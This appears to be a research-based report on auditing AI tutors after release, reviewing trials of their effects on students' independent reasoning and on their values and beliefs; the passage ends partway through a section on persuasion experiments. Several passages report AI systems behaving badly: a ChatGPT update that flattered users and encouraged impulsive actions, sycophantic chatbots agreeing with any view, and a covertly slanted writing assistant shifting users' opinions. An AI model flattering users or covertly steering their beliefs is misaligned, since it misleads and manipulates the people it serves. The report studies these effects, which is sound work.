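# Auditing AI Tutors After Release for Effects on Students' Reasoning and Values

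## What it means to audit an AI tutor after release

An AI tutor is software built on a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) that helps students learn through dialogue. It may be a product made for teaching or a general chatbot that a school or student has set up to teach. Auditing a tutor after release means repeatedly checking whether the students who use it can still reason without it, and whether their values and beliefs have shifted in a direction nobody openly chose. Schools usually adopt a tutor before anyone has evidence of these effects, and the tutor keeps changing afterward.

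A mathematics course at Carnegie Mellon University shows how homework marks can mislead auditors. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (Chen, Judicke et al., 2026) reports a study of 153 undergraduates who were learning to write proofs. After the first midterm, the researchers gave 75 randomly chosen students an AI tutor; the other 78 got it after the second midterm. The tutor combined a chatbot for questions with a tool that commented on students' draft proofs. While only the first group had access, its homework scores were 2.56 points higher on a scale of roughly 100, after adjustment for earlier homework. On the second midterm, which everyone took without AI, the early group averaged 69.95 and the waiting group 71.52, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

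To decide well whether to keep the tutor, a department needs more than homework results, which alone would favor keeping it. It needs to know whether students can write a proof without the tutor, and how they would have done if they had never used it. It also needs to know whether the exam result rules out real harm or merely fails to show any, and whether next year's software will be the version the researchers tested. A mathematics exam also cannot measure how a year of conversation with a tutor has affected a student's opinions.

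### The terms

Unaided performance, which the second midterm measured, is what a student can do without the tutor or any other AI. Independent reasoning is the broader ability and readiness to work through an unfamiliar problem or argument, and to judge one's own answer, without AI help. A student can pass a closed-book exam on familiar kinds of proof and still turn to the chatbot as soon as a problem looks unfamiliar. One of the Carnegie Mellon students told the interviewers that the system gave reassurance about problems already finished, but "not entirely" about new ones. *Do AI tutors empower or enslave learners?* (Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) argues that deferring to fluent AI answers weakens students' ability to question them. It is a position paper, so it is more useful for deciding what to check than for estimating how often these effects occur.

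Favero and colleagues also worry about conformity, the possibility that persuasive feedback from one system nudges many students towards the same views. Here, value steering means systematically pushing students' values or contested beliefs in one direction, either by means other than reasons they can examine or without an openly stated educational aim. For example, a history tutor that gives warmer feedback to essays on one side of a live controversy is steering students, even if nobody at the company intended it. The definition excludes a citizenship course that announces its aim of encouraging people to vote and gives arguments that students can dispute.

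A tutor version is one fixed combination of model, instructions, settings and interface, and a change to any of them makes a new version. The Carnegie Mellon chatbot ran on an OpenAI model snapshot dated August 2024, with instructions to withhold final answers and ask guiding questions instead. If those instructions were deleted, the trial's results would describe a tutor that no longer exists. Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation*, call such software a "moving intervention". They don't think every update requires researchers to start over, because teaching functions such as adaptive practice can remain when the model changes. That seems right, but somebody has to judge how much of the old evidence still applies, and they need a record of what changed to do so.

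A post-deployment audit is a repeated, documented check of a tutor's effects on real students after release, done by someone able to report bad results. The Carnegie Mellon study meets most of this definition, but not the requirement that the check be repeated. Students kept their access until the end of the course, but the budget for data collection ran out at the third midterm, so the analysis omits the final exam.

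### Reading a classroom trial

Suppose a teacher offers an AI tutor to sixty pupils and thirty sign up. If those thirty score higher than the rest in June, the tutor may have helped, or the keener pupils may have signed up. In a randomised trial, the teacher draws the thirty names from a hat, so chance alone decides who gets the tutor and who carries on without it in the control group. At Carnegie Mellon, the control group was the 78 students who had to wait.

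The later part of that study lacked random assignment, which makes its results harder to interpret. Everyone had access by then, students chose how much to use the chatbot, and each additional 100 messages was associated with a score 3.02 points lower on the third midterm. Chen and colleagues suspect that students were handing over their thinking, and they recommend against open-ended chatbots as tutors. But less confident students also sent more messages. The researchers adjusted for confidence and earlier exam marks, yet students who were struggling for some other reason may have asked for more help. The recommendation may well be right, but the randomised part of the study can't support it, because the early group received the chatbot and the feedback tool together.

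A gain of two marks is hard to interpret without knowing how much pupils' marks vary. The standard deviation (SD) measures that spread and is roughly the typical distance between a pupil's score and the class average. An effect size is the difference between groups divided by the SD, so in a class with an SD of 10 marks, a two-mark gain is 0.2 SD. In one trial, Harrison and colleagues tested Medly, an AI tutoring platform, in English secondary-school science and found a gain of 2.56 marks on a 35-mark test, or 0.33 SD. The homework gain in the Carnegie Mellon trial was also 2.56 points, but the waiting group's scores had an SD of 10.88 on one assignment and 15.91 on the other, so the effect size was only 0.16 to 0.24 SD.

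If the teacher put the names back in the hat and drew again, the two groups would differ a little even if the tutor did nothing at all. The standard error is the typical size of that wobble. For a simple comparison of two groups with n₁ and n₂ pupils it is

SE = SD × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

With thirty pupils in each group and a standard deviation of 10, the standard error is about 2.6 marks. With 300 in each group, it is about 0.8. Researchers call a result statistically significant when a gap at least that large would turn up less than 5% of the time if the tutor made no difference, which means the estimate has to be at least about twice its standard error. The teacher's two-mark gain falls well short of that threshold with thirty pupils in each group but meets it with 300.

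The Carnegie Mellon homework gain of 2.56 points had a standard error of 1.22, so it was just statistically significant at the 5% level. On the exam, after adjustment for the first midterm, the early group scored 2.47 points lower, with a standard error of about 1.6, which was not significant. That result doesn't rule out harm, because the 95% confidence interval, meaning the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from a loss of 5.60 points to a gain of 0.66. First-midterm scores had a standard deviation of about 12 points, so the tutor may have lowered exam scores by nearly half a standard deviation or had no noticeable effect. A trial like this one would need about 760 students for an 80% chance of detecting a true loss of two points, and the whole course enrolled 308.

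### Practice scores and lasting learning

Psychologists distinguished practice scores from learning long before chatbots existed. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, define learning as relatively permanent change that supports later recall and use in new settings, and performance as what an observer can measure during practice or just after it. In a 1929 experiment they review, two groups studied lists of words until they could recall every one. One group stopped there, and the other continued for the same number of trials again. Both had perfect practice scores, but the second group remembered more on tests up to 28 days later. A method that raises practice scores can even lead to less learning than one that doesn't. Repeating the same material in one sitting usually raises scores during the session, but spreading the practice out usually improves retention more.

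AI help widens the gap between students' practice scores and what they can do alone, because the scores now include the software's work. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who played a game with AI help finished with 27.26 discs out of 64 on average, against 21.52 for people who played alone. In later rounds without AI, they had no reliable advantage. The players who did best with the help tended to do worse without it (a correlation of −0.31, where −1 would be a perfect reversal). The AI group also rated their own success in the unaided rounds higher than the comparison group did, which is a reason not to rely on students' own reports of how much they have learned.

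Practice with AI does not always lower students' unaided scores, though some trials, including one in Turkish high schools, have found that it did. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) found that undergraduates with access to AI scored roughly a quarter of a standard deviation higher on a test after one study session and kept a smaller lead a week later. Students with access were also more likely to break the rules during the first test, so the first result may somewhat overstate the benefit of AI.

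*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) sets out conditions for a fair test of lasting learning from AI fact-checking tools, and they carry over easily to tutors. People should take the later test without the tool or any equivalent AI, on items they have not seen, and after a delay. Researchers should also specify the activity the tool is being compared with, because a student can learn more from a tutor than from no extra practice and still learn less than from the same hour of working alone. In the Medly trial, the comparison was with pupils' own revision, which in some classes already included other digital platforms, so the 0.33 SD gain is relative to that revision only.

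### Why testing before release is not enough

Developers can learn a good deal about a tutor before any student uses it. *ExplainRoute* (Gai, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes a pre-release audit of a programming tutor designed to ask questions and never give the answer. The tutor reads a line of Java code and a learner's explanation of it, judges the explanation, and replies with a single question. The researchers ran it on 443 stored explanations that they had held back during development. An automatic checker confirmed that every reply had the required format and an empty answer field, and a separate check confirmed that every reply quoted code that appears in the line. A second language model rated the quality of replies to 93 of the explanations, giving an average score of 4.52 out of 5, and three teaching assistants rated replies to 40.

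The exercise exposed a fault in how the tutor judged explanations. Experts scored 265 of the explanations as poor, and the tutor labelled 26 of these incorrect and 109 adequate. Choosing replies to suit these unreliable diagnoses worked no better than using the same style of question every time, which is useful to know before a class depends on the tutor.

No student used the tutor during the audit, so it did not test what happens when students get bored with the questions or demand the answer, or how they score on a test a month later. The researchers rightly claim no learning gains. Gai and colleagues also point out that a question's wording can give away the answer even when the answer field is empty. The models ran on a university's servers under in-house names that match no publicly fixed version, so an outsider could not confirm that a tutor released later was the one audited.

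Real students press tutors for answers. The Carnegie Mellon chatbot also had instructions to withhold them, but one student got the factorisation by typing "I don't know, tell me" and then "Tell me the answer". About half of the chatbot's users (51 of 106) opened at least one session by asking for an answer outright. Trials can also include protection that ordinary release lacks. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reported good results with 165 pupils in five UK schools, where expert human tutors checked every message before it went out. The experts approved 76.4% of the drafts with at most a character or two changed. If a school buys such a tutor without the experts, its pupils will also receive the kind of drafts that the experts changed more heavily or held back.

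An AI tutor's software can also change after release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a ChatGPT update that went wrong. In April 2025 the company released a version that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The version had done well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. It began to withdraw the update three days after completing the rollout. A class using ChatGPT as its tutor would have changed versions twice in under a week, the first time without a proper announcement. OpenAI made five major updates to the same model in about a year, including this one.

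Slow harms are the hardest to catch before release. *StudentBench* (2026), a continuing comparison of AI and human tutors that adds new models as they appear, tests students immediately after one hour of tutoring. The Medly trial lasted four weeks. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months and estimates that taking up AI raised homework scores by 18% and lowered monthly exam scores by 20% within six months. The exam loss equals 1.4 standard deviations of students' average marks, or about half that many standard deviations of marks within one subject, which is the more usual measure. The full loss on high school and college entrance exams took about two years to appear.

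Those figures need careful interpretation because the students chose whether and when to start using AI, and they mostly used general chatbots, not tutors, to get homework done. The estimate also assumes that students who took up AI would otherwise have kept pace with those who never did, but a teenager who begins to outsource homework may already have been losing interest. Even if the true loss is much smaller, the timing matters for audits because little of the effect was visible in the first month.

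Education researchers faced versions of these problems well before language models, and an audit can use three of their lessons. Effects that look large in small, closely managed studies tend to shrink when ordinary schools adopt the product. Students and teachers seldom use a product as its designers planned; at Carnegie Mellon, 16 of the 75 students with early access had not used the tutor by the second midterm. Studies that find no benefit, or find harm, are less likely to be published, so published results make products look better than they are.

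## How a tutor can weaken or strengthen independent reasoning

A pupil factorising x² + 5x + 6 has to find two numbers that multiply to 6 and add to 5. She may try 1 and 6 before she reaches 2 and 3, and the exercise is meant to make her practise this search. If a tutor gives her (x + 2)(x + 3), she can check it in a few seconds and move on without searching. She gets the correct answer but less practice, and she may believe she can now factorise. After enough exercises like this, she may also come to expect answers within seconds and give up sooner when none arrives. If the tutor instead asks her which pairs of numbers multiply to 6, it helps her continue but leaves the search to her. Results from randomised trials are consistent with both accounts.

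### When the tutor supplies the answer

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025) compared the two kinds of tutor in Turkish high-school mathematics. About 1,000 pupils in three grades took part in four 90-minute sessions over a semester. Some practised with OpenAI's GPT-4 through an ordinary chat interface, others used a guarded version that gave hints designed by teachers and withheld answers, and the rest practised without AI.

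According to KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*, pupils who practised with unrestricted GPT-4 solved 48% more problems correctly than pupils without AI, and those with the guarded tutor solved 127% more. On a later exam without AI, the unrestricted group scored 17% lower than the group that had practised without AI. If the latter had averaged 60 marks, the unrestricted group would have averaged about 50. The guarded group scored about the same as the group that had practised without AI. An earlier version of the study's paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, suggests that pupils tried to use GPT-4 as a "crutch" and, when they managed to, did worse on their own.

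The safeguards removed the harm, but pupils showed no detectable gain in learning even though their practice scores were more than twice as high. The guarded version withheld answers and drew on teachers' hints, while the other version did neither, so the trial can't show which difference protected the pupils.

Li, Liu and Ye found a similar harm, and a larger benefit from guidance, in *Is ChatGPT a Boon or a Bane for Learning?*, a working paper dated January 2026. They randomised 583 students in 12 analytics courses at Chinese universities to practise with standard ChatGPT, a guided version or a search engine. According to *The Answer Machine*, a review of the paper from the Humanitarians AI project, students with standard ChatGPT scored 7.14 points higher than the search-engine group in practice but 4.18 points lower on a paper exam without tools, while students with the guided version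 scored 9.23 points higher than the search-engine group on the exam. The two chatbots used the same model, but the guided one had about 200 words of instructions telling it to break problems down, supply background knowledge and never give the final answer.

How students spent their time may explain the difference in exam scores. Those with the guided version spent about half a minute longer on each problem, an increase of 49%, and asked more follow-up questions. Each extra minute of practice with it was associated with 4.3 more exam points, while extra time with standard ChatGPT was associated with no improvement. Because students chose how long to practise, this pattern is weaker evidence than the difference in exam scores between the two randomly assigned chatbots.

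Students can learn less when they hand mental work to a tool, which psychologists call cognitive offloading. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, a Stanford University review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues (2026), describes several studies of this effect. In a study by Kosmyna and colleagues, 83% of participants who wrote essays with a chatbot could not quote a line from their own essay, compared with 11% of those who used a search engine or no tool. Barcaui asked 85 Brazilian business students to prepare a presentation and gave them a surprise test 45 days later. The students who had used ChatGPT scored lower, but they had also spent 3.2 hours preparing, compared with 5.8 hours for the others, so it is unclear whether they learned less per hour or only studied for less time.

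Rismanchian and colleagues, whose work is also in the Stanford review, found signs of offloading in 3.2 million records from an online mathematics platform. They compared text problems, which are easy to paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which are harder to paste. After ChatGPT's release, older students spent less time on the text problems when unsupervised. On supervised tests of the same kinds of material, the odds of a correct answer to a text problem fell by about 25% relative to graph problems. The comparison helps rule out a general decline in students' ability or effort, which should have affected both kinds of problem, but the records don't show who used a chatbot.

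Handing one part of a task to AI can also reduce a student's effort on the rest. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes model a student who reads about a topic and then writes an essay on it. Normally, reading both teaches the student and improves the essay. If AI writes the essay, further reading no longer improves it, so the student has less reason to read. Their data fit this model. Students who had AI do the work spent about 32% less time reading and searching than students who used it mainly for explanations. Their essays scored 1.5 SD above the comparison group's while they had AI, and slightly below it when everyone wrote unaided a week later. However, only 9% of the AI users had it do the work, which in an experiment of 211 students means a handful of people.

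### Giving up sooner and feeling too sure

Independent reasoning includes a willingness to try, which a student can lose without forgetting any mathematics. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, measured this willingness with a button for skipping problems. They recruited 1,222 adults in the United States through an online research platform for three experiments. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems. One group had an assistant based on GPT-5 that already had the solution to each problem, so participants could get it by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. Mistakes carried no penalty and pay did not depend on the score, so anyone willing to try had no reason to skip.

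People who had used the assistant solved 57% of the last three problems and skipped 20%, while the comparison group solved 74% and skipped 11%. Part of that gap arose because the researchers dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This removed weak solvers from the comparison group but kept weak solvers whose correct answers had come from the AI.

The second experiment corrected this by testing everyone on three easy fraction problems before the assistant appeared. The AI group then solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% in the comparison group, an effect of −0.20 SD. The AI group skipped 10% and the comparison group 7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The third experiment used reading questions from practice materials for the SAT, the US college admission test. The AI group solved 76% and skipped 8%, while the comparison group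 solved 89% and skipped 1%. Skips included any answer given too quickly for the person to have read the text.

All three experiments found lower unaided scores after only 10 to 15 minutes with an assistant. The evidence on persistence is weaker than the paper's title implies, since the better-designed fraction experiment did not clearly confirm an effect on it. Losing a tool halfway through a task may also annoy people, and Liu and colleagues did not test anyone after the session ended. To explain the effect, they suggest that instant answers could change people's sense of how long a problem should take, and that people who never struggle alone may never find out what they can do. No one has yet tested either explanation directly.

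How people used the assistant seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about as many as the comparison group, which was never offered the assistant. The few in the AI group who said they had not used the assistant solved 89%. More capable or more motivated people probably chose not to use it, even though the groups had scored similarly on the short pretest. Self-selection may also explain some of the gap between people who asked for answers and those who asked for hints.

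Students who overestimate what they have learned have little reason to practise more or to tell a teacher that something is wrong. In the Turkish trial, students who used AI were too optimistic about their learning, and Knowledge at Wharton reports that even high achievers were. In Li, Liu and Ye's study, students were more likely to describe the work as productively challenging when they had standard ChatGPT, the version that lowered exam scores. They rated the guided version as more useful but used the standard one 12.9% more often. A company that judged its tutor by usage would therefore have preferred the harmful version.

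Using AI doesn't always make students overconfident. At the end of their study, Contractor and Reyes asked students to estimate AI's effect on their delayed test scores. Students who had been allowed to use AI guessed a gain of 3.0 percentage points, and the measured gain was 3.9 points. Students who hadn't been allowed to use it guessed that it would have raised their scores by 25.5 points. Using AI seems to have made the first group's estimates more realistic, perhaps because they had just taken two tests without it.

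### How a tutor can help students think

A tutor can respond to a particular mistake as soon as a student makes it, which a textbook cannot do. LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching, did this in a trial on the mathematics platform Eedi. When a pupil answered the first question of a unit wrongly, the software gave LearnLM the question, the wrong answer and an explanation of the misconception behind it. Under the expert supervision already described, LearnLM then drafted questions to help the pupil find the mistake. Other pupils chatted with a human tutor working alone or read a hint written in advance.

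The most important outcome here is whether pupils correctly answered the first question of the next unit, before receiving any help with it. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports that they did so 66.2% of the time after a LearnLM session, 60.7% after a session with a human tutor alone and 56.2% after a written hint. The advantage over human tutors could plausibly be anything from −1.4 to +12.4 percentage points, so the trial supports the claim that LearnLM with an expert checking it did about as well as the expert alone, but only suggests that it did better. The advantage over written hints is much clearer. When pupils immediately retried the question they had got wrong, 93.0% succeeded after a LearnLM session, against 65.4% after a hint, but by the next unit the gap had narrowed to 10 points.

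An AI tutor can also keep questioning pupils for too long, even when the questions are good. When the supervising tutors changed LearnLM's drafts, 44.3% of their edits adjusted the pace, usually because a pupil was getting frustrated. One tutor described children who had the right answer and wanted to leave while the software kept prompting them to explain how they got it. A tutor that always withholds answers may therefore make pupils less persistent too, by teaching them that asking for help is tedious.

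Asking students to explain their reasoning addresses a different part of the problem, because it makes them put an argument into words and notice where it fails. Walker and colleagues include a trial by Kao and colleagues with 90 Taiwanese tenth-graders. Students who used ChatGPT's Study Mode, which asks questions and comments on the replies, scored higher on argumentation and critical thinking than students who received feedback from classmates or did no extra activity. Those skills are closer to independent reasoning than what a mathematics exam measures, though the trial was small.

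Students can also use a chatbot to get unstuck while reading. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) studied this with 334 university students in a Berlin laboratory. The students had 25 minutes to study a seven-page extract from an economics textbook and then took a multiple-choice test without the text or any AI. Those who had a chatbot built around the course material scored 0.23 SD higher on average than those who had only the text.

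Students who had access to the chatbot throughout scored 0.34 SD above the comparison group. Students who had to read for ten minutes before the chatbot appeared scored 0.13 SD above it, which was not a significant gain. The researchers had expected the students who waited to learn more. The difference between the two chatbot groups just missed significance at the 5% level (p = 0.066), so it is evidence against a large benefit from waiting, but weaker evidence for a benefit from immediate access.

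The chat records suggest a plausible reason. Students with unrestricted access still read for nearly six minutes before their first question, then asked more as they went on. Those who had to wait sent a burst of questions as soon as they could, perhaps because confusion had built up. Fischer and colleagues also found that, after the test, both chatbot groups felt about 0.2 SD more confident than the comparison group, although only one had clearly learned more.

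It is less certain that AI tutors help by increasing the amount of practice. The guided chatbot in Li, Liu and Ye's trial slowed students down, but they learned more. In a trial that Walker and colleagues summarise, Oreopoulos and colleagues added an AI tutor to a mathematics platform for 6,997 American middle-school pupils, who then completed fewer questions and learned no more overall. Chung and colleagues gave 770 Taiwanese high-school students the same AI tutor in a five-month Python course. Students whose practice problems came in an order that adapted to how they were working scored 0.15 SD higher than the others on an unaided certification test. Greater engagement seems to explain this gain better than the number of problems does.

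The largest of the favourable trials changed the whole lesson. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports on 1,763 pupils in 48 classes at 12 junior secondary schools in Sierra Leone. Google and its partner Fab AI randomly chose half the classes to use Guided Learning, a Gemini chatbot feature designed for teaching, in half of their mathematics lessons for eight weeks. The teacher introduced each topic and wrote prompts to start the conversation. Pupils worked in pairs on a shared device, one typing and the other taking notes, and the class then discussed what it had learned. The other classes had their usual lessons.

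An outside company, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and ran the mathematics tests and scored them without knowing which classes had used Gemini. Among the 1,423 pupils who took the tests both before and after, those in the Gemini classes gained 0.258 SD more than those in the other classes. The confidence interval runs from 0.027 to 0.488, so the benefit may have been tiny or very large. Another Gemini model classified the tutor's messages and found direct solutions in only 2.1% and guiding questions in 76.4%. The benefit may have come from those questions, talking to a partner, the planned lessons or the combination. Google describes the teachers as essential to the result.

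### Why the trials disagree

The Stanford review, which gives the widest view of the evidence, covers 52 studies that its researchers judged strong enough to support causal conclusions, up from 20 in March 2026. Of these, 42 concern tools that students use themselves. Walker and colleagues conclude that AI looks more likely to help when students use it to understand material than when they use it to produce work, but neither use has a consistent effect. Most of the new studies took place in universities and colleges, and only five of the new studies of student tools were in American schools.

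The trials described above differ in so many respects that a simple count of good and bad results would mean little.

| Students and tool | Compared with | Time with the tool | Result without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish high-school pupils, unrestricted GPT-4 | Practice without AI | Four 90-minute sessions | 17% lower |
| Turkish high-school pupils, guarded GPT-4 | Practice without AI | Four 90-minute sessions | About the same |
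| Chinese university students, standard ChatGPT | Search engine | Practice in 12 courses | 4.18 points lower |
| Chinese university students, guided ChatGPT | Search engine | Practice in 12 courses | 9.23 points higher |
| American adults, GPT-5 with solutions | Same problems without AI | 10–15 minutes | 0.20 to 0.45 SD lower |
| American undergraduates, any chatbot | Web and library without AI | Up to 35 minutes | 0.28 SD higher, then 0.21 SD a week later |
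| Berlin university students, textbook chatbot | Textbook alone | Up to 25 minutes | 0.23 SD higher |
| British pupils, supervised LearnLM | Human tutor alone | Short chats after mistakes | 66.2% against 60.7% |
| Sierra Leonean pupils, Gemini in lessons | Usual lessons | About 15 hours over eight weeks | 0.258 SD higher |

The tutor's design is the only explanation that researchers have repeatedly tested by random assignment. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments in which everyone had the same AI tool, but some learners received instructions or software settings that pushed them to think for themselves. In four of the six, those learners scored higher afterwards. The gains ranged from about 0.13 SD, for English pupils who also had to take notes, to 0.78 SD, for students who followed a structured sequence of prompts. They include the 0.18 SD difference between the two Turkish tutors.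 In one of the other two experiments, written guidance made students paste fewer questions into the chatbot but did not raise their exam scores, so a change in how students use a tutor does not prove that they learned more.

Withholding answers doesn't reliably help either. In a trial by Cao and colleagues, part of the Stanford review, 199 American college students practised with chatbots that used GPT-5. Those who received the correct answer and an explanation straight away did better on the later test than those who first received encouragement and hints. Students learning a new principle may learn more from a clear explanation than from guessing, whereas a pupil practising a method she has already been taught loses the practice if someone else applies it. The Turkish and Berlin results would fit this account, since the Turkish pupils were solving problems and the Berlin students were trying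 to understand a text. None of the trials in the table tested it by giving the same students the same tutor for both kinds of work.

More accurate models probably won't solve the problem on their own. GPT-4's mistakes in mathematics may have caused some of the harm in Turkey, but the assistant in the American fraction experiments had the right solution to every problem, and people who used it still did worse afterwards. A reliable tutor gives students even less reason to check its work or try the problem themselves.

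A tutor can appear to help or harm students depending on what the comparison group was doing. The Berlin comparison group spent 25 minutes alone with seven pages, and could not take notes or open another website. A chatbot may have given students something useful to do while others reread. In Sierra Leone, where qualified teachers are scarce, Gemini may have added more than it would in a well-staffed school. The LearnLM trial used a much harder comparison, expert human tutors, and a Harvard physics trial compared its AI tutor with an active-learning class. None of these trials tested one tutor version against both strong and weak teaching, which researchers would need to do to find out how much the comparison matters.

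Fixed study time may also help explain the favourable results. The Berlin students could not leave early, and most of Contractor and Reyes's students used the full 35 minutes, so any time AI saved on one activity went into another part of the same task. Students working at home can stop early. Strömberg and colleagues' long study of Chinese secondary students fits this explanation. Homework time fell from 64 to 45 minutes, according to The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost*, and the exam losses were concentrated among the students who finished fastest. AI users who took as long as non-users scored about the same. But the study did not assign students to work quickly or slowly, and a trial that did so with the same tutor would be a far better test.

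Age alone can't explain the pattern. School pupils did worse in Turkey and better in Sierra Leone, and university students did better in Berlin and worse with standard ChatGPT in China. Age could still matter alongside other factors, since younger pupils may find it harder to resist asking for the answer. Fischer and colleagues found the clearest gains among students who said they rarely put off important work or cared little about avoiding boredom, but they consider these comparisons only suggestive because the subgroups were small. None of the trials in the table gave the same tutor version to children and adults under the same conditions.

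The length of exposure doesn't clearly explain the differences in results either, because harm appeared within 15 minutes in one set of experiments and benefit appeared after eight weeks in another. Neither result is much evidence about the effects of a year of daily use. Early harm might fade as students learn to use a tutor well, or grow as they fall behind and need more help. Early gains could fade as the novelty wears off. Walker and colleagues found follow-up tests showing that some gains last several days to a week, but no evidence yet on whether they last much longer.

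The choice of test could also explain part of the disagreement. Some trials tested students on problems like those they had practised, some on facts from a text, and one on the opening question of a new topic. Even within Li, Liu and Ye's trial, standard ChatGPT did more harm on multiple-choice and similar questions, at 7.7 points, than on the exam as a whole. No team gave its students another team's test, so nobody knows how students who used the Berlin chatbot would have done on the Turkish exam, or the reverse.

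The trials also differed in which students benefited most. In Berlin, the gains were concentrated among students who started with less knowledge. In China, the guided chatbot helped most when students already knew the course material. In Sierra Leone, the average gain was 0.258 SD, and the benefit was 0.195 SD larger for each additional standard deviation of starting mathematics skill. This implies that a pupil one standard deviation below average gained only about 0.06 SD. Reading may explain some of this, because weak readers have trouble learning from a tutor that teaches through text, and Google lists literacy among the barriers it suspects. A school would learn very little about pupils who start behind from an audit that reported only the average gain.

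## How a tutor can shift students' values and beliefs

A tutor that raised every score in those trials could still change what students believe. For example, a class of fifteen-year-olds might discuss whether their country should build more nuclear power stations. People disagree about this partly because they dispute the facts and partly because they weigh safety, cost and the climate differently. A tutor could push the class towards one answer in several ways, most of which could happen without anyone intending it.

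### Five routes

The simplest way a tutor can shift students' views is through its choice of facts and examples. In a lesson on nuclear power, it could describe the Chernobyl accident in detail and never mention deaths from the air pollution that coal plants cause. A student who checked each sentence would find nothing false. If the tutor had chosen different true examples, the same class might well have come to favor nuclear power instead of opposing it.

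The framing of a question can tilt a discussion before anyone offers a fact. "How can we protect people from nuclear power?" and "How can we close the coal plants sooner?" tend to lead to different answers. The slant may also come from the student's wording. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tests whether models' answers follow the loaded terms and premises in a question. For example, one version of an immigration question opens with pressure on public services, and another opens with economic growth. If a tutor follows such cues, two students who ask the same question in different words will get different lessons.

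A tutor's feedback can also shift students' views, though more slowly. If the tutor praises essays for nuclear power and asks for more evidence in equally good essays against it, a student who wants good marks will learn that it is easier to argue for nuclear power. Her essays won't show whether, by the end of term, she holds that view or only writes it.

Some tutors may agree with whatever the student thinks. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) points out that a chatbot is likely to say yes whether someone asks if films are getting longer or if they are getting shorter. In the nuclear lesson, such a tutor would tell both the supporter and the opponent that they had made a good point. Each might leave more certain of their view, while the average opinion of the class stayed the same.

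The last route is deliberate instruction by a vendor, school or government. A government that is building reactors could require the tutor to present them as safe. A simple instruction may not be enough. *Political Plasticity* (2026) reports limited success in shifting models' political answers with simple instructions, and then tries instructions that spell out a position on each topic, such as immigration or vaccine mandates. A model can also lean one way without instructions. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) says in its overview that most larger models lean slightly left on average.

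Asking a tutor for its opinion may not reveal a bias. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) notes that most assistants answer a direct question about abortion by saying they have no personal opinions, so its method draws them into longer arguments. Safety tests made for tutors don't yet solve this problem. Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues (2026), in *SAFETUTORS*, list 48 risks, including one-sided claims, distorted history or ethics, and hidden replacement of the curriculum. But their test questions cover only mathematics, physics and chemistry, where a student is unlikely to ask about anything politically contested.

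### What a new politics textbook did in China

The best evidence that teaching materials can change students' political attitudes predates AI tutors. Between 2004 and 2010, China introduced a new high-school politics course, province by province. Official documents said the wider reform should give students "a correct worldview". Students who started high school a year after their neighbours could have an entirely different textbook. The word "election" appeared twice in the old books and 120 times in the new ones.

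In *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017), Cantoni, Chen and colleagues used the new course's staggered introduction to separate its effect from differences between provinces and age groups. In 2013 they surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University, up to four years after the students had left school. Those who had taken the new course trusted government officials more, thought China more democratic and were more sceptical of free markets. Where the course changed attitudes, the shift was around 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations.

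Several details suggest that the course itself caused the change. If the new cohorts were simply more trusting, their trust in banks, charities and people in general might have risen, but it did not. Students' accounts of how their teachers taught barely differed between the two courses. The results were also similar for science students, for whom the politics exam mattered much less.

The government also wanted the course to make students care more about the environment, but their attitudes moved slightly the other way, possibly by chance. Effects on national and ethnic identity were too small to distinguish from zero. Students who had taken the course were less likely to have invested in stocks and bonds, which fits their scepticism about markets, but their political activity did not clearly change.

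Only 18.6% of invited students answered the online survey. The researchers later gave paper copies to students who had not taken part, and 347 responded. Estimates from these responses were in the same direction as the original ones for 8 of 12 groups of questions. Peking University students are also unusual because they had learned the textbook well enough to get in, which could make the effect larger than elsewhere, and have a reputation for criticising the government, which could make it smaller.

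An AI tutor could influence students less or more than a textbook does. A student may use a tutor for twenty minutes a week, whereas a national politics course is compulsory, takes three years and leads to an exam. But a tutor writes a different text for every student, and a parent or inspector may never see most of it. Cantoni and colleagues could buy both textbooks and count the words.

### What short conversations do to adults' opinions

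Experiments with chatbots show that opinions can shift quickly, though nearly all of them involve adults and last only minutes. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) describes an early experiment that resembles getting help with an essay. The researchers asked 1,506 American adults to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had an assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences. The researchers had secretly set the assistant to favour one side.

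In a survey after the task, 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone, a difference of 0.22 SD. The critical assistant moved opinion by 0.19 SD the other way. Even people who spent four to six minutes on the post followed the assistant's slant, so laziness doesn't fully explain what people wrote. Few noticed the slant, with 30% saying the suggestions were unbalanced when the assistant contradicted their own view and only 10% when it supported their view.

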